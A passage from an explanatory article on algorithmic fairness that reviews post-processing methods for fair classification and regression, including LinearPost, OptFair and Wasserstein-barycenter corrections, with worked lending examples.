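The in-processing methods sometimes had higher accuracy, but in most cases they couldn't reach disparities as small as LinearPost's. This looks less favorable to post-processing than Cruz and Hardt's finding that post-processing matched or beat all other methods. The set-up may explain some of the difference. Cruz and Hardt used a separate threshold for each group, whereas LinearPost had to predict group membership here. The in-processing methods could also train on the data that LinearPost reserved for the correction, which doubled their training set on Adult.

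Xian and Zhao attribute the in-processing methods' larger disparities to difficulties with optimization. Adversarial training is unstable because its two networks have opposing objectives, and Reductions needs many rounds of retraining. They ran Reductions for 50 rounds, the default in the software they used, and wrote their own version of adversarial training. More rounds or better tuning might have reduced these disparities, but would have taken more computing time.

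Xian and Zhao also ran LinearPost with and without calibrating the predictions first. Calibration often improved fairness, accuracy or both, as the theory suggests, but not consistently across datasets and models. Giving the predictor access to group membership generally raised accuracy and in most cases allowed smaller disparities.

The correction took less than a second on Adult. On BiasBios, it took 39 seconds for demographic parity and 47 minutes for equalized odds, which needs 3,136 constraints because it compares the sexes on every combination of true and predicted occupation.

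### Two practical limits

The number of constraints also grows quickly when a developer wants fairness for combinations of attributes. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 groups, and each further attribute multiplies that number. Many of these groups will be small, so their rates will be hard to estimate. Xian and Zhao suggest replacing the single large linear program with an algorithm that builds the correction step by step, but leave this to future work.

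LinearPost's fairness also doesn't hold if the thresholds change later. In the earlier example, thresholds of 0.7 for group A and 0.3 for group B approve half of each group. If a recession leads the bank to raise both by 0.25, nobody in A qualifies but B's 0.8 scorers still do, so the approval rates become 0% and 50%. The bank would have to rerun the correction for its new lending policy. Xian and Zhao consider it an open problem to post-process scores so that they stay both fair and optimal at every threshold.

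### Language models behind an interface

Customers of a commercial language model can usually only query it. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) applied LinearPost, Reductions and another in-processing method, MinDiff, to predictions from GPT-4o and three open models from the Llama and Gemma families. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the label and about the group, such as which race a person is likely to be if their income is above $50,000. They converted the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers into a small set of numbers for each person, recalibrated these numbers on labeled examples and trained a fair classifier on them.

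On Adult, this reduces each person to four numbers, compared with 97 in the original table and 4,096 in the internal representation of the smaller Llama model. With fewer than 1,000 labeled examples, LinearPost did best with the four numbers, because a classifier with so few inputs has little room to overfit. With more examples, it did better with the original table than with the four numbers, and with many more, it also did better with the internal representations. Customers of a closed model can't access those representations, so they can't use some information that could improve the classifier.

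Leaving out the group questions made the results worse in nearly all cases, which fits the theory, since LinearPost's formula needs g(x, k). The exceptions have plausible explanations. On COMPAS, the model's answers identified race with a balanced accuracy of only 66%, so they added little. On BiasBios, a person's sex could be predicted with 88% balanced accuracy from the predicted probabilities of the 28 occupations alone.

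### Doing without the continuity assumption

The theorem behind LinearPost assumes that almost everyone has a single best class after the adjustment. This holds if scores are spread continuously but can fail if many people share a score, so LinearPost adds a little noise. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the continuity assumption with a much weaker one, that at least one classifier satisfies the criterion exactly. This is always true for the usual criteria, because a bank can satisfy them by approving everyone. They proved that for any tolerance above zero, some optimal classifier always picks the class with the highest adjusted score and breaks ties by lottery.

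The theorem doesn't give the odds of that lottery. To obtain them, their method, OptFair, adds a small reward for randomness, and the probability of class *i* becomes

exp(βᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(βⱼ/τ),

where βᵢ is the adjusted score of class *i* and τ is the size of the reward. For the 0.6 scorers of whom the bank should approve 40%, the adjusted score for approval has to be about 0.4τ below that for denial. People with a clear best class receive it almost always if τ is small.

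For a classifier built from the true probabilities, the reward adds at most τ ln *k* to the error, or 1.6 percentage points with five classes and τ = 0.01. A smaller τ limits this increase, but in the guarantee for finite data it also magnifies the effect of estimation errors. In practice, OptFair differs from LinearPost less than their assumptions suggest, because LinearPost's noise also separates people with tied scores at random. OptFair's more practical novelty may be that its smooth formula allows a form of gradient descent instead of a large linear program. Xian and colleagues had suggested this kind of method in 2023.

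Zhang and colleagues, who are outside Zhao's group, also tested LinearPost. They compared the post-processing version of their method, OptFair, with LinearPost, FairProjection and a third method, FRAPPÉ, on Adult, ACSIncome, Brazilian college entrance exams and celebrity photographs. They left out the 2023 algorithm because it requires knowing the person's group. OptFair had the best balance of accuracy and fairness overall. That result deserves the same caution as those in which LinearPost did best, since in each case the developers of the winning method ran the comparison.

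OptFair also has an in-processing version, which showed a larger advantage over its competitors than the post-processing version did. Zhang and colleagues also tried combining the two, training with the in-processing version until the disparity fell below a set level and then post-processing the resulting model. On the two datasets they tested, the combination generally did not outperform the better of the two methods used alone.

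## What changes when the model predicts a number instead of a class?

In regression, the model predicts a number, such as a repayment probability that a bank uses to set each applicant's interest rate. Demographic parity is stricter here than in classification. The predictions must have the same distribution in every group, so the same share of each group falls below any cutoff. A common measure of violations is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two groups' shares below the same cutoff.

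### Averaging the groups rank by rank

For attribute-aware regression, researchers found the cost of parity in 2020, two years before Xian, Yin and Zhao found the minimum error for classification. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proved that the smallest possible increase in mean squared error is

min over ν of Σₐ *w*ₐ W₂²(*r*ₐ, ν).

Here *r*ₐ is the distribution of the best unconstrained predictions in group a, *w*ₐ is the group's share of the population, and ν can be any distribution on the number line. W₂² is the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently derived a similar result that also covers predictions made up of several numbers.

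The formula follows from a property of squared error. The best unconstrained prediction for a person is the average outcome among people with the same features. Moving the prediction away from that average by a distance *d* adds exactly *d*² to its expected squared error, however noisy the outcomes are. Moving every group's predictions onto the barycenter therefore achieves parity with the smallest increase in expected squared error.

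On a number line, optimal transport keeps each group's members in order, so the barycenter gives someone at the 70th percentile of their own group the weighted average of all the groups' 70th percentiles. In the earlier example with two equally large groups, A's scores were 0.9 and 0.6 and B's were 0.8 and 0.2. The upper half of each group now gets a score of 0.85 and the lower half gets 0.4. The mean squared error rises from 0.1625 to about 0.184, almost entirely because the lower halves' scores move by 0.2.

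In classification, every score had to move to one of a few classes, which incurred a transport cost even without a fairness criterion. In regression, predictions can stay where they are if there is no constraint, so the whole transport cost comes from enforcing parity. The barycenter can also lie anywhere on the line. As in classification, no randomization is needed when the predictions are continuously distributed.

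The corrected scores also stay fair when the bank changes its cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the bank approves half of each group, as the best fair classifier did. If it raises the cutoff to 0.75, it still approves half of each. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, credit Gaucher and colleagues with a stronger result for two classes and known groups. A cutoff on these scores gives the best fair classifier even when wrongly approving someone is better or worse than wrongly denying them. In this case, one set of scores is fair and optimal at every cutoff, which LinearPost does not guarantee.

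As in classification, the correction needs a sample of applicants from each group but not their outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues proved that the expected parity gap is at most 6/√(*N* + 1), where *N* is the sample size of the smaller of the two groups compared. With 10,000 applicants sampled from that group, the limit is 0.06. This limit holds for any model, however inaccurate, because a little random noise breaks ties between predictions.

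### Zhao's lower bound for regression

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, extended the earlier lower bound for classifiers to numerical predictions. Under exact parity,

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ W*ₚ*(Y₀, Y₁),

where Y₀ and Y₁ are the distributions of the true outcomes in the two groups. For *p* = 1 the error is the mean absolute error, and for *p* = 2 it is the root-mean-square error.

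The proof resembles the one for classification. Within each group, pairing each person's prediction with their true outcome is one way to match the distribution of predictions to the distribution of outcomes. The Wasserstein distance between these distributions is the smallest error any such matching can give, so the group's error is at least that distance. Because both groups have the same distribution of predictions, the triangle inequality then gives the result. If the outcomes are yes or no and *p* = 1, the distance between the two groups' outcome distributions is the difference in base rates, as in Zhao and Gordon's bound. Zhao states the theorem for attribute-blind predictors, but the proof also works for attribute-aware ones.

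An example in the paper shows that the bound can be exact. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same normal distribution of skill, with mean 0 and variance 1. Pay equals skill minus 1 in the first group and skill plus 1 in the second. The two pay distributions have the same shape but lie 2 apart, so the two groups' root-mean-square errors must sum to at least 2. A model that predicts a person's skill as their pay satisfies parity and is off by 1 for everyone, so its errors sum to 2.

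| Mean squared error | Best without parity | Best with parity | Cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-aware | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribute-blind | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under parity, the attribute-aware and attribute-blind models make the same predictions and have the same error. Parity appears to add no error to the blind model only because that model was already worse without the constraint. The choice between them should therefore depend on their errors under parity. By that measure, an attribute-aware model can never be worse than a blind one, as in classification.

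Zhao also states informally that, with noiseless outcomes, parity always increases an attribute-aware model's error more than a blind one's. The proof doesn't establish this, because it compares the exact increase for the aware model with only a lower bound on the increase for the blind one. In the first lending example, where 75% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 would repay, the opposite is true if the only feature is a perfect indicator of repayment. Without parity, both models predict perfectly. Under parity, a blind model has to treat all repayers alike, and since group 1 has more of them, the distributions match only if everyone gets the same prediction. The best such prediction is 0.625, which has a mean squared error of 0.234. An aware model can reduce the error to 0.0625 by predicting 0.5 for a third of group 1's repayers and half of group 2's defaulters, and the correct 0 or 1 for everyone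 else.

One of the benefits in the paper's title concerns individual fairness. Suppose a model's predictions for two people never differ by more than ρ times the distance between their features. Zhao proved that the groups' mean absolute errors then differ by at most √(ρ² + 1) times the Wasserstein distance between the groups' joint distributions of features and outcomes. Treating similar people similarly therefore leads to similar accuracy for both groups if their distributions are similar, but the guarantee is weak if they are far apart. In the pay example, the bound is about 2.8, although the model that predicts skill is equally accurate for both groups.

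In an experiment on law students' records, Zhao trained a neural network with a penalty on the distance between its internal representations of the groups. The strongest penalty reduced the parity gap from 0.296 to 0.048, while the overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035. A weaker penalty lowered the error to 0.030. Zhao suspects that a restriction on the network's weights prevented overfitting. If so, the unpenalized network was not the best available, and the experiment is a poor measure of how much parity must raise the error.

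### Correcting a model with private data

The barycenter correction depends on each group's distribution of predictions, which the bank estimates from real applicants. If the correction changed noticeably when one applicant's record changed, it could reveal something about that person. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an attribute-aware method that limits this risk. Under its privacy criterion, replacing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and ε = 0.1 allows a change of up to about 11%.

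The method divides the range of predictions into *k* bins and counts how many people from each group fall into each bin. It then adds Laplace noise, a random number that averages 2/ε people in size, to every count. After turning the noisy counts into valid distributions, it uses a linear program to compute their barycenter on the bin midpoints. To correct a new prediction, it rounds the prediction to the nearest midpoint and moves it according to the group's transport plan, choosing the destination at random if the plan splits a bin. Only the counting uses individual records, so the later steps can't weaken the privacy guarantee. The bank must also train the original model privately.

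The method can also aim for approximate parity, where each group has its own target distribution and all targets are within α/2 of a common distribution in Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Xian and colleagues proved that the lowest possible increase in squared error is then the smallest mean squared change in predictions that moves every group to such a target.

The number of bins affects accuracy in two ways. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit on the additional error from the correction is

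√(*k*/*n*) + *k*/(*n*ε) + 1/*k*.

The first term comes from the limited sample, the second from the privacy noise and the third from rounding. More bins reduce the rounding error but leave fewer people in each bin, so the noise matters more. If the sample is large enough for the privacy noise to be minor, the best number of bins grows like *n*^(1/3).

Fairness depends only on how accurately the method estimates the groups' distributions. Rounding makes predictions less precise but doesn't by itself create a gap between the groups, so the fairness guarantee has no 1/*k* term. Fewer bins therefore favor parity over accuracy.

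The researchers tested the method on two datasets. Communities & Crime has two groups, and the task is to predict violent crime rates. Law School has 21,983 applicants in four racial groups, and the task is to predict undergraduate grades on a scale from 1 to 4. The smallest group had 679 training examples in the first dataset and 628 in the second. On both datasets, stronger privacy made little difference until ε fell to about 0.1 or the number of bins became very large. Rounding usually added little error compared with enforcing parity.

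At ε = 0.1 on Law School, 60 bins gave worse results than 36 almost everywhere, plausibly because of the size of the noise. Even with 36 bins, the smallest group averages about 17 people per bin, while the noise averages 20 people. As with LinearPost, aiming for exact parity can then fit the correction to noise.

A single bin gives everyone the same prediction, which achieves exact parity. On the Law School dataset, this had a mean squared error of 0.6772, or a root mean squared error of about 0.8 grade points. The method predicts the midpoint of the grade range. Predicting the average grade for everyone would probably have a lower error, because the average is the constant that minimizes squared error.

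All these tests used the true grades and crime rates in place of a trained model's predictions, so the errors measure what the correction adds to a perfect model. For a real model, if outcomes are scaled to a range of at most 1, the guarantee allows additional error of up to five times the average distance between the model's predictions and the best possible ones. The researchers also tried many tolerances and numbers of bins and plotted the best results. A bank that used private data to choose these settings would have to protect that step as well.

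### How much data fair regression needs

The error guarantee of Chzhen and colleagues can't shrink faster than *n*^(−1/2), even when the error of ordinary regression can. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) removed this limit for attribute-aware models under smoothness conditions on the transport. In one case, the error from estimating the transport shrinks like *n*^(−2/3), so eight times as much data cuts it by a factor of four. If ordinary regression is harder than estimating the transport, as is common with images and text, fair regression has the same optimal rate as ordinary regression. A developer can then concentrate on making the original model accurate. However, the optimization in Fukuchi's algorithm may be difficult in practice.

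Some stricter fairness criteria require more data. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) study whether a prediction would stay the same if a person belonged to another group. In their causal model, this amounts to parity among people with the same underlying ability, which they assume the features reveal. Their post-processing method compares people within narrow ranges of ability, and its error bound shrinks at a rate of about *n*^(−1/3), where *n* is the number of samples. They prove that no method can beat this rate in general. Halving the error bound therefore takes about eight times as much data.

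### Other losses and partial parity

The best way to combine the groups' predictions at each rank depends on how the developer measures error. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, showed that for many loss functions, the best fair predictor gives each rank the number with the lowest weighted average loss across the groups. For squared error and cross-entropy, a common loss for probabilities, that number is the weighted average of the groups' predictions. For absolute error, it is a median that generally has no simple formula.

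Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, allow some difference between the groups but limit it using the Wasserstein distance. This distance can be very different from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If everyone in one group gets a score of 0.50 and everyone in the other gets 0.51, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1, the maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01.

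For two groups and squared error, they found formulas for three versions of the limit. Applied to the bank's scores, where group A is ahead by 0.1 in the upper half and by 0.4 in the lower half, the formulas give these results:

| Limit | Remaining gap, upper half | Remaining gap, lower half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average gap at most 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Root-mean-square gap at most half its original size | 0.05 | 0.2 |
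| Largest gap at most 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Limiting the average gap removes the small difference completely and leaves most of the large one, while limiting the largest gap does the opposite. The choice of distance therefore determines which applicants benefit.

### One method for aware and blind models

An attribute-blind model can't look up a person's rank within their group. Divol and Gaucher showed that, for two groups, the best blind predictor still solves a barycenter problem, but it uses two numbers for each person. One is the best unconstrained prediction. The other, Δ, shows how strongly the person's features point to one group:

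Δ(x) = P(group 1 | x)/*w*₁ − P(group 2 | x)/*w*₂.

The optimal plan pairs people whose features suggest group 1 with people whose features suggest group 2 and gives both the same prediction. Each person's score moves in proportion to the size of their Δ. Suppose the plan pairs someone with a score of 0.8 and a Δ of 1.6 with someone with a score of 0.4 and a Δ of −0.4. Both get 0.48, so the first person's score falls by 0.32 and the second's rises by 0.08. Anyone whose Δ is zero keeps their original score.

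This can change the order of people within a group, which the attribute-aware correction never does. If another member of the first person's group had a score of 0.7 and a Δ of zero, that member would now rank higher. The model may therefore penalize someone for features that are typical of a group but don't help predict repayment. Divol and Gaucher call this indirect disparate treatment, which a rule against using the group is supposed to prevent. They also proved that a cutoff on the fair scores no longer always gives the best fair classifier. It does so at every cutoff only if the best classifier never accepts someone at a higher cutoff whom it rejects at a lower one.

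Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, extended this approach to approximate parity and used the same equations for aware and blind models. If the features include the person's group, Δ depends only on the group, and the exact-parity solution becomes the weighted average of Chzhen and colleagues. If the features include only an unreliable record of the group, the case falls between aware and blind.

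Their algorithm, FAUST, estimates the two numbers for each person, computes the transport plan on a sample, and trains a small model to apply the result to new people. On the Law School and Communities & Crime datasets, it matched or outperformed two existing attribute-blind methods and ran up to 28 times faster than one of them. Simply guessing each person's group and then applying the attribute-aware correction gave a worse balance of accuracy and fairness. FAUST so far handles only two groups, and its developers have not yet proved how quickly its results approach the optimum as the sample grows.
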